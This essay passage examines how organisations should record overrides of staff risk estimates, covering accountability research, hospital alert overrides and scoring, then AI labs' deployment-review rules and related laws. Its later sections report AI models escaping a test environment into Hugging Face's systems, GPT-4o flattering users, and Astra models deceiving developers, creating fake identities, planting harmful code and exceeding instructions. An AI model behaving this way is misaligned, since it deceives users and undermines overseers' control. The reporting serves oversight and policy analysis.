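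These findings may differ because only some of the people studied had a default. The forecasters and doctors had a sensible one, which was to keep the forecast or prescribe nothing, and having to give a reason made them depart from it less often. The people judging bugs had no default, so a reason could help them only by improving their judgement, and it didn't. If so, requiring a reason will mostly prevent the pump manager's weakest overrides. It will do much less to improve the ones she still makes, and it will help only if her engineers' estimates are usually better than her first impressions. *Against Your Better Judgment*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, advises companies to make managers justify their adjustments in writing. That seems a sound way to reduce the number of adjustments.

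### Who will read the reasons, and when she learns of it

Psychologists study written reasons as part of their research on accountability. In a 1999 review of that research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found no general answer to whether accountability helps. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People think more self-critically only when they expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

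*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested what people do in other conditions. Participants gave their views on controversial issues, either in confidence or expecting to defend them to someone. Those who knew that person's politics tended to shift their views toward them, which saves effort. Those who didn't know had to anticipate several objections and thought in more complex ways. People who had already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

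Timing also mattered in an earlier experiment by Tetlock, who gave people the evidence from a murder case in different orders. The items they read first influenced most people's view of the defendant's guilt. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict prevented this effect, but telling them afterwards did not.

The pump manager will often be poorly placed to think clearly when she fills in the override form. Suppose she tells the board in January that the pumps will be running by spring, reads the engineers' estimate in March, and then opens the form. She has a commitment to defend, and she knows the board wants to hear that it is safe to go ahead. The form will probably improve her arguments for going ahead rather than her judgment. To get the benefit Tetlock describes, she would have to know about the form before she promised anything, and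 write for a reviewer who had not shown which answer he preferred.

The reviewer should also come from outside her department. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment that simulated a meeting about an advertisement. In an advertising agency, researchers tend to favour numbers, and creative staff tend to favour empathy and personal judgement. Having to justify a decision can push each group further towards the method its colleagues respect, and make agreement harder. An operations manager writing for other operations managers may likewise rely on the schedule, because they will find it convincing.

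### Answering for the method or for the result

An organisation must also choose whether to hold the manager accountable for how she decided (process accountability) or for how things turned out (outcome accountability). A 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates supports process accountability. People who had to justify their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 30% likely happened closer to 30% of the time. But Hoffmann and colleagues note that, in the same study, they also used irrelevant information more often, perhaps because a longer list of factors looks more thorough.

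de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the advantage depends on the task. In three studies, process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue contributed separately to the answer. It had no such advantage when the clues interacted, as cold and worn seals might in a pump. Their comparison was with people who answered for results, while Hoffmann's team compared people who explained themselves with people who didn't. Both could therefore be right, if answering for results makes people worse and explaining makes little difference.

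Holding people accountable for outcomes rather than methods may work better when they have longer experience of the task. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. The groups that answered for either or both did better than the group that answered for neither. Answering for accuracy improved individual forecasts more than answering for methods, but forecasters who answered for their methods shared more useful knowledge with others. Unlike participants in most of the laboratory studies, these forecasters kept learning how earlier questions had turned out and could adjust.

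A manager who makes 40 overrides a year with quick results is in much the same position as these forecasters, and the organisation can score her accuracy. A manager who makes two a year, about dangers that may take a decade to appear, will learn almost nothing from her results, so reviewers must judge her mainly on how she decided. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* notes that most real systems judge both process and outcomes.

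### Fifty alerts a day

Hospitals have tested required reasons on a far larger scale. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks it against the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and shows a warning if it finds a problem. The doctor can override the warning, usually after picking a reason from a menu. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts.

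Many of those overrides are right. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined two million outpatient prescriptions in the United States, which had set off about 157,000 alerts. Doctors overrode just over half of the alerts. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53% appropriate, ranging from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about kidney function. A hospital that knew only its overall override rate could not tell which alerts to remove and which to make harder to dismiss.

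The reasons doctors pick when they override an alert are often useless for judging whether the override was justified. In a 2004 study of allergy alerts, doctors overrode 80%, and the most common reason, at 55%, was "Aware/Will monitor". That describes what the doctor knows and intends, but doesn't explain why the drug is worth the risk. The stated reason may also be untrue. Sarah Slight and colleagues looked at 121 overrides in which a doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, and the patients' charts showed that the doctor had done so in only 43. In other cases, doctors wrote that a patient had already taken the two drugs in the alert together, but the researchers found no sign of it.

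The number of irrelevant alerts explains this better than laziness does. In the allergy study, only about one alert in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest warned about related drugs. A doctor who sees dozens of mostly irrelevant warnings a day learns to dismiss them quickly, and the menu gives her a fast way to do it.

Doctors seem to accept more alerts when software sorts them by importance. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals whose software used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. The first hospital's software treated all the warnings alike. The second's blocked the worst combinations, interrupted doctors for the moderate ones and displayed the mildest without interrupting. Doctors accepted 10% of the moderate warnings at the first hospital and 29% at the second. That difference is large, but the researchers did not assign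 hospitals at random, and accepting more warnings doesn't prove that patients did better.

Blocking can also cause harm. In a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, software nearly always stopped doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Doctors gave up the combination after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the comparison group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

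Most organisations make far fewer overrides than a hospital, but they can create the same problem by requiring a full record for every small departure from advice. A manager who fills in 30 forms a month will soon give stock answers. It would be better to ask for one line on minor departures and keep the long form for the few that could do serious harm. If a manager writes "will monitor" on the long form, someone should check a month later whether the monitoring is happening.

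### How good records go bad

Even the long form can get worse with use. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record the reason for every change to a forecast, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. The results differ because survey answers describe the official procedure, while the researchers watched people do the work.

Lawyers can be one cause of vague written reasons. In 2014, General Motors paid a $35 million penalty for being slow to report a faulty ignition switch that could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags. The settlement made public a 2008 company presentation that listed 69 words and phrases for employees to avoid when writing about safety. Some of the advice was reasonable, such as not comparing a car to the Titanic. But the presentation also suggested replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design"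 and "problem" with "issue" or "matter". Such wording might protect the company if plaintiffs or journalists read the documents, but it could also make it harder for a colleague to find out which faults could kill someone.

An organisation can't remove the legal risk, but it can limit lawyers to correcting factual errors in the estimate and putting their advice in a separate note, so that the engineers decide how to describe the danger. The record should also state that reviewers will judge the decision by what the manager knew when she made it. That statement won't bind a court, but it gives a manager who took a warning seriously a reason to say so in writing.

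People also write vaguely to avoid an argument, even when they have no legal worries. A quick test is to black out the probabilities, give the reasons to two colleagues, and ask each to write down what chance of failure they think the manager had in mind. If one writes 3% and the other 25%, the manager needs to rewrite the reasons.

Reasons written afterwards are harder to detect because the person writing them may believe them. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.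 A manager would probably notice if someone reversed her choice of pump, because it matters more than a choice between strangers' faces, but she might still misremember why she made it.

Professionals explain events just as easily. Fildes and Goodwin retell an example from December 2003, on the day news broke that American forces had captured Saddam Hussein. The price of US Treasury bonds rose, and Bloomberg News gave the capture as the reason. Half an hour later the price fell, and Bloomberg gave the same reason.

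The simplest remedy is for the purchasing system to hold the pump order until the manager has signed the record, so that a computer timestamps the signature. In an emergency, she could leave a one-minute voice message and write the rest within a day. If she writes it later than that, the record should be labeled "late", and reviewers should give its reasons less weight.

Reviewers also need to find patterns across many records. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024) recommends recording reason codes, short labels such as "customer call" or "price change", to help planners learn from their past adjustments. Codes are easy to count, but as the hospitals found, people tend to pick any option that will close the menu. The manager could instead write a sentence in her own words, and a reviewer could add the code later.

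### Scoring ten overrides

*Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts* (Harvey, 2005) lists several conditions that make adjustments more likely to succeed, including keeping records that let people see how their past adjustments turned out. For costs and delays the comparison is simple, because every finished project has a final cost and date, but it requires keeping the figure from each stage. *Judgmental adjustments to the forecast* (2015), a post on the blog of the software company SAS, recommends saving the original forecast, each person's change to it and the final approved version. It also warns against counting only whether a change went in the right direction. If the software forecasts 100, a planner raises this to 110 and the result is 101, the change went in the right direction but increased the error from 1 to 9.

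Probabilities are harder to score, because a single project either fails or doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of failure and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a manager overrides her staff on the facts in ten similar cases. Each time, they put the chance of failure at 30% and she puts it at 10%. When a project succeeds, the staff add 0.3² = 0.09 to their total and she adds 0.1² = 0.01. When one fails, they add 0.7² = 0.49 and she adds 0.9² = 0.81.

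| Failures in ten cases | Staff's score | Manager's score | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.090 | Manager |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.170 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.250 | Staff |

If two of the ten projects fail, the manager and the staff tie, because 20% is halfway between her estimate of 10% and their estimate of 30%. One more or one fewer failure would decide who looks better, and that difference could easily be due to chance. If the cases are independent and the true failure rate is 30%, as the staff estimated, the manager will still look better about 15% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, as she estimated, the staff will look better about 7% of the time. With 50 cases instead of ten, those chances fall to about 4% and 1%. An organisation that makes ten such overrides a year should therefore wait several years before it concludes that a manager is good or bad at them, or pool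 the results of several managers to learn about overrides in general.

This table should include only overrides in which the manager disputed the staff's estimate. A manager who accepted the staff's 30% but weighed it differently will get the same score as the staff. If she adds safeguards, reviewers should score the staff's revised estimate for the new plan, not the original 30%.

Good Judgment (2022), a company that runs forecasting projects, used Brier scores to compare the accuracy of original and revised forecasts in 1,921 cases where someone revised a forecast within 30 days. Accuracy improved most with revisions made on the same day, when little could have happened in the world. The forecasters' comments suggested that some of these revisions corrected mistakes in the original forecast. Reviewers of overrides should look for such corrections too, because a manager who fixes a misplaced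 decimal point improves the estimate without showing that her technical judgment is better than the staff's.

### When the disaster is rare

None of this works for the dangers people worry about most. Suppose staff put the chance of a disaster at 1% per decision and the manager puts it at 0.1%. Even if the staff are right, 100 decisions in a row will pass without a disaster about 37% of the time. Such a run may make the manager feel vindicated, but it is only about 2.5 times as likely if she is right as if the staff are.

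The Brier score is also a poor guide here. If exactly one of the 100 decisions ends in disaster, as the staff would expect, they score 0.0099 and she scores 0.0100, nearly the same, even though she underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. The likelihood ratio separates them better, favouring the staff by about four to one. That is still modest evidence, and the organisation gets it only after a disaster.

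An organization can learn without waiting for a disaster by scoring forecasts of the steps that lead to one. Suppose engineers estimate a 1% chance that a pump will flood its station during the winter. They think 10% of pumps will leak and that crews will miss one leak in ten until it is too late. The manager agrees about the crews but thinks only 1% of pumps will leak, so her estimate is 0.1%. Among 100 pumps, the engineers expect about ten leaks and she expects about one. A single winter could settle most of the disagreement even if no station floods. This only works if both sides write down how they reached their figures before the winter starts.

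Near-misses can serve the same purpose, provided people recognise them. Gas got past the seals on flights before the Challenger disaster, and managers came to treat these near-misses as normal. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this tendency on students, NASA staff and contractors. They described a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. In one version the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, and the mission survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the flaw caused the mission to fail. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure.

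The staff should therefore agree on what will count as a near-miss before the pumps go in. If a passer-by happens to notice a leak two days before the next monthly inspection, the organisation should count it as a near-miss, and so as evidence for the engineers' estimate, even though nothing flooded. A leak that a crew finds during the inspection is not a near-miss, because the inspection is a safeguard meant to catch leaks.

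### Judging the decision without knowing how it ended

The spacecraft managers had made the same decisions, but people rated them by outcomes that depended on luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988. In one of their cases, a doctor had to decide whether to operate on a man with heart trouble, knowing that 8% of patients died from the operation. Some students read that the man had recovered, and others that he had died. They thought the doctor had reasoned better when the man lived, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. When asked, students mostly agreed that the result shouldn't affect their rating. A replication published in 2023, with several hundred participants, found the same bias.

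The psychologist Don Moore says in Nonrival's *Learning from forecasts that don't turn out well* that once people know what happened, they remember the reasons it was likely and find it harder to recall the evidence against it. A reviewer who knows that a pump failed will notice the third engineer's remark about the seals and wonder how anyone could have missed it.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough, since the students in Baron and Hershey's study believed they should ignore it and were still influenced by it. Hiding the outcome is a better method. One reviewer gets the record as it stood when the decision was signed, mixed in with records of decisions that ended differently, and rates the evidence and the reasoning. A second reviewer then adds the results and does the scoring. A small organisation may have to borrow a reviewer from elsewhere, because everyone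 inside it will know how the decision turned out.

The 2004 allergy study shows that experts can judge an override separately from its outcome. Its reviewers looked at 320 patients whose doctors had overridden an alert and found that the drug had harmed 19 of them. They still judged all 19 overrides justifiable, because the patients had needed the drugs and the risk had been reasonable at the time. Disciplining those doctors would have punished good decisions and taught others to withhold drugs that patients needed.

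### When the override stops something

An override can usually embarrass a manager only if it lets a project go ahead, because a cancelled project can't fail. If she worries about her reputation, she will learn to be cautious even when caution leads to a worse result.

Sometimes there is evidence of how a cancelled project would have turned out. Another utility may install the same pumps, or the organisation can test one it rejected. NASA got a little evidence of this kind from Starliner's safe landing. An organisation that makes many similar decisions can compare outcomes under strict and lenient managers who receive cases at random, as researchers did with bail judges. It could even choose at random which projects go ahead, but only for close calls with low stakes.

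When no comparison exists, the organisation can still record how much it gave up by being cautious if the staff were right. Suppose a manager cancels ten projects, each with a benefit of 15 and a possible loss of 200, and her staff had put the chance of that loss at 5%. By their estimate, each project was worth 5 on average (15 minus an expected loss of 10), so cancelling all ten gave up 50. If she put the chance at 10%, she would have expected each project to lose 5 on average, so by her estimate cancelling them saved 50. Nobody can yet tell which estimate is right, but with both on file, her superior can decide whether the difference of 100 justifies a proper test.

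## What AI developers and laws now require, and what has happened in practice

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff test it, a group of advisers usually recommends whether to go ahead, and a senior person decides. This process, called a *deployment review*, has much the same parts as the decision about the pumps. The largest developers publish their rules for it, which are fairly clear about who advises and who decides but much vaguer about what anyone has to write when the decision goes against the advice.

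### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons, enable large cyberattacks, or speed up AI research so much that people can't keep up with the risks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Staff test each model that might cross a danger threshold and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model does cross one, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well the protections work, and the *residual risk* (the risk that remains with the protections in place). They send both reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the protections too weak and suggest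 stronger ones.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He can reject the group's advice or decide without it, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review his decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI promises to document the reports its advisory group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to document a chief executive's decision to reject the group's advice, or the reasons for it. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning, with redactions where necessary. But it could keep that promise by explaining why it went ahead without disclosing that the group had advised against it. The Commerce Department's announcement about the 2020 census likewise did not mention internal opposition to its decision.

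Employees are better placed than the public to notice if the company releases a model that the group advised against, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework, but rejecting the group's advice is not a breach.

The chief executive or his designate also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A chief executive who disliked the members' objections could replace them when their terms end. By contrast, the Pentagon's head of cost estimates needs the Senate's consent, so the defense secretary can't simply pick someone who will agree with him.

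OpenAI must publicly acknowledge one kind of override. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, on the grounds that the danger already exists. It must first confirm rigorously that the competitor has done this and judge that relaxing its own protections would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. These requirements do not apply when the chief executive overrides his advisers only because he thinks they are too cautious.

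In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The older framework remains the foundation. The new document has a much lower threshold and includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to write down why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Recording those conditions resembles the line in the pump manager's record about what would reverse her decision. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the justification, but OpenAI doesn't promise to record where the two differ.

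OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer protections. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers instead found themselves having to prove that launching was unsafe.

### What changed after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them broke out of the isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could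 do. If the estimate itself was too low, a rule about recording overrides might not have helped, because there may have been no warning to override.

The old framework was still in use two weeks later. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the announcement linked to the page on the 2025 version.

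Later that month OpenAI went further on written reasons. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Writing reasons before training would at least cover some of the decisions that can make a release hard to stop later, a concern Rosenbacke and colleagues raised.

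OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, describes how the company isolates models, blocks dangerous actions and monitors behaviour, from research to public release. These controls mostly apply to the models rather than the executives. None of the announcements since August appears to require the chief executive to explain why he rejects his advisers' recommendation, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished rewrite of the framework by the end of November.

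Outsiders can't be sure how OpenAI organises the people who make the estimates. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation. For overrides, it matters whether the people who estimate a model's dangers work for someone who gains from releasing it, and the spokesperson's answer is somewhat reassuring on that point.

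### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a rule that could bring a disagreement to its board's attention. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied for most of 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. If they approved it, they first had to send their decision, the underlying report and any feedback from staff and outside experts to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who appoint part of the board. A tester's objection could reach the board and trustees this way only if someone had asked for feedback before the decision, which the policy described as likely in high-stakes cases but did not require.

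Version 3.0, which replaced that policy in February 2026, relies more on publication. Every few months Anthropic issues a Risk Report that explains what its models can do, which dangers it has considered and how much risk it thinks remains. Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This makes the written reasons more important, because a company that decides case by case has more to explain than one that must pause at a fixed threshold.

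Anthropic had already tried a format that keeps disagreements visible. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Reviews by a separate Anthropic team and by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, were published alongside it. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning, and readers could see both without relying on Anthropic's summary. This was an easy case, though, because the reviewers and the company agreed on the conclusion.

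Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of capability. The company then releases the model only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework doesn't name a person responsible for that finding, an arrangement that Rosenbacke and colleagues warned about.

### What the law requires

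The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | Reasons for release | Who sees them | Staff who disagreed |
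|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Why the risks are acceptable, what would change that, and how the company decided | The EU's AI Office; the public gets at most a summary | The company should let staff challenge decisions, but need not report that they did |
| California | A summary of the risk assessments, and a general account of how the company uses them in release decisions | The public, with redactions | Protected if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law |
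| New York | Much the same as in California | The public, with redactions | No separate protection in the act |

The EU code comes closest to requiring an override record. The company must send the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's risks, including the safety margins. The justification must also cover the conditions under which it might fail, and OpenAI has promised to record these in almost the same words. The company must also describe how it made the decision, including whether outside experts influenced it. If the company's own advisers opposed the release, the company ought to include that in an honest description, but the code mentions only outsiders. The code also calls for a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions without retaliation, and suggests anonymous staff surveys as one way to check for it.

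California's law requires less justification. The largest developers must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, but they don't have to explain why they judged a particular release worth the risk. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that falsely claimed its safety staff had supported a release would be taking a legal risk.

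The same law protects employees who work on critical safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company and send them monthly updates on the company's response. This helps a tester who believes that a release could kill people, but it does much less for one who estimated a 3% chance of a serious failure and was overruled by a chief executive who assumed 1%. It isn't clear that this disagreement counts as a danger she can report. A monthly update may also arrive after the release.

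New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so developers would have had to justify each release. The final act dropped the ban and largely follows California's approach, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

As written, the EU code and both states' laws would allow a chief executive to release a model against written advice and not disclose that advice, unless the omission made another statement misleading. Lawsuits may reveal more than the rules require companies to disclose. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as describing 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety. These are allegations,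 but if the case goes far enough, the state could demand internal records of how OpenAI made its decisions. OpenAI's staff may also write less down if they expect this, as General Motors' staff did after the company gave them a list of words to avoid.

### When testers said GPT-4o felt off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model flattered them, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

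The update had done well on automated tests, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out a model by talking to it, had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

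A vague unease is about the weakest form a staff estimate can take, and a manager who cancelled every update that seemed slightly wrong to someone would release very few. The testers gave no probability and, by OpenAI's account, did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI also had no test for flattery that could have confirmed or dismissed their concern.

But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose an update has a 20% chance of being flattering, and that a good update wins an A/B test 80% of the time while a flattering one wins 90% of the time, because people enjoy flattery. A win would then slightly raise the chance that the update is flattering, to about 22%. These figures are invented, but the direction is plausible. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened an older check on flattery, so asking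 users whether they liked the result was unlikely to reveal the fault. If the executives had been required to write down why the A/B test addressed the testers' concern, they might have noticed that it didn't.

OpenAI was unusually frank in its explanation. Within a week, it had disclosed what the testers felt, what the measurements showed and which of the two it had preferred, but not who made the decision, how many testers objected or what exactly they had said. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had written that it had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Both accounts may be accurate. A record of the testers' comments from before the launch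 would show how clear the warning was.

The Preparedness Framework probably would not have produced one. Ten days before the launch, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because those risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and it planned to handle them through other policies. The update could therefore reach the public without the Safety Advisory Group advising on its tone. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

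### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI acted on its staff's findings from internal tests and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, planned for October. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, relays Saachi Jain's explanation to the Wall Street Journal that the model had done badly on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

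The decision became public the day before OpenAI's annual event for developers, and some users threatened to move to Anthropic. OpenAI seems to have accepted its testers' estimate despite these commercial drawbacks. Jackson expects cynics to dismiss the announcement as a way of making the model sound powerful, but points out that investors have been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

Outsiders learned less about this decision than about the one on GPT-4o. They know the direction of the test results, but not the scores, what score would have been good enough, whether anyone argued for releasing the model, or who made the final choice. OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model, so at some point it will have to decide whether the problem is fixed. The public has no earlier standard to judge that decision against.

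The missing threshold matters more because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped harmful code into shared software. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use, although the institute's Robert Kirk noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release Astra and shelve the other model, but readers can't tell whether, for instance, the shelved model scored much worse or the company became stricter after the summer's incidents.

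OpenAI may have learned to listen to its testers between the two decisions, but the decisions also differ in other ways. The testers in 2026 had scores, which are harder to dismiss than the feeling the testers had in 2025. The dangers were also much greater the second time. Outsiders know about both cases mainly through OpenAI. It had to explain the first because the update failed in public, but it could choose how much to explain about the second.

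### Staff surveys as evidence

Anthropic has tried to quantify its employees' impressions of its models. One threshold in its 2025 policy was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. By early 2026 its models scored so well on the automated tests that a high score was no longer enough to determine whether a model had reached that threshold, so Anthropic also asked staff who used the models heavily. It reports their answers in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

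For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 16 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software around it. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Such a wide range suggests that they were measuring different things or guessing.

Some of the staff counted in the zero result had initially been more optimistic about the model. When Anthropic followed up, it found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic disclosed this and warned that such assessments would become more ambiguous as models improved.

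Checking whether people understood a question is good practice, and "entry-level researcher" is hard to define. But checking only the answers that would force the company to act can skew the count. Suppose that four of 16 people answer yes, 12 answer no, and a quarter of each group misunderstood the question. If the company asks only the four again, one changes to no and the number of yeses falls to three. If it asks everyone again, three noes also become yeses and the number rises to six.

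The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports the next survey, in which one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Another four gave it an even chance of doing so with three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had the time before. That may be right, but this time the correction was only a prediction of what staff would say, made by the company whose decision depended on it. Readers could see the original answers and discount the prediction if they wished.

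These surveys are also a poor substitute for a dissent process. Anthropic chose the question and the respondents, who use its models every day and may own shares in the company. They could overrate a model because they are enthusiastic about it, or underrate a danger because they stand to gain from its release. The form also has no place for respondents to say that the company is asking about the wrong danger.

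### Outside evaluators inside the company

An outsider with enough access could check whether a company had reported its staff's views fairly. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

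Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and examine whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in a model's training. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish its findings, according to ITPro.

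Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the evaluators have very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

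The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but he finds that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI linked the programme to a different promise, the independent assessments it had accepted under an accord with the White House.

Apollo's terms matter most for learning about overruled staff. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

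Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she put the chance of a serious failure at 10% and that an executive went ahead based on an estimate of 1%. If they disagreed in a meeting and nobody took notes, Apollo has no other way to establish this, and OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so a careful reader would know that something was missing. If OpenAI had written an override record, Apollo could have asked for it instead of relying on the engineer's memory.

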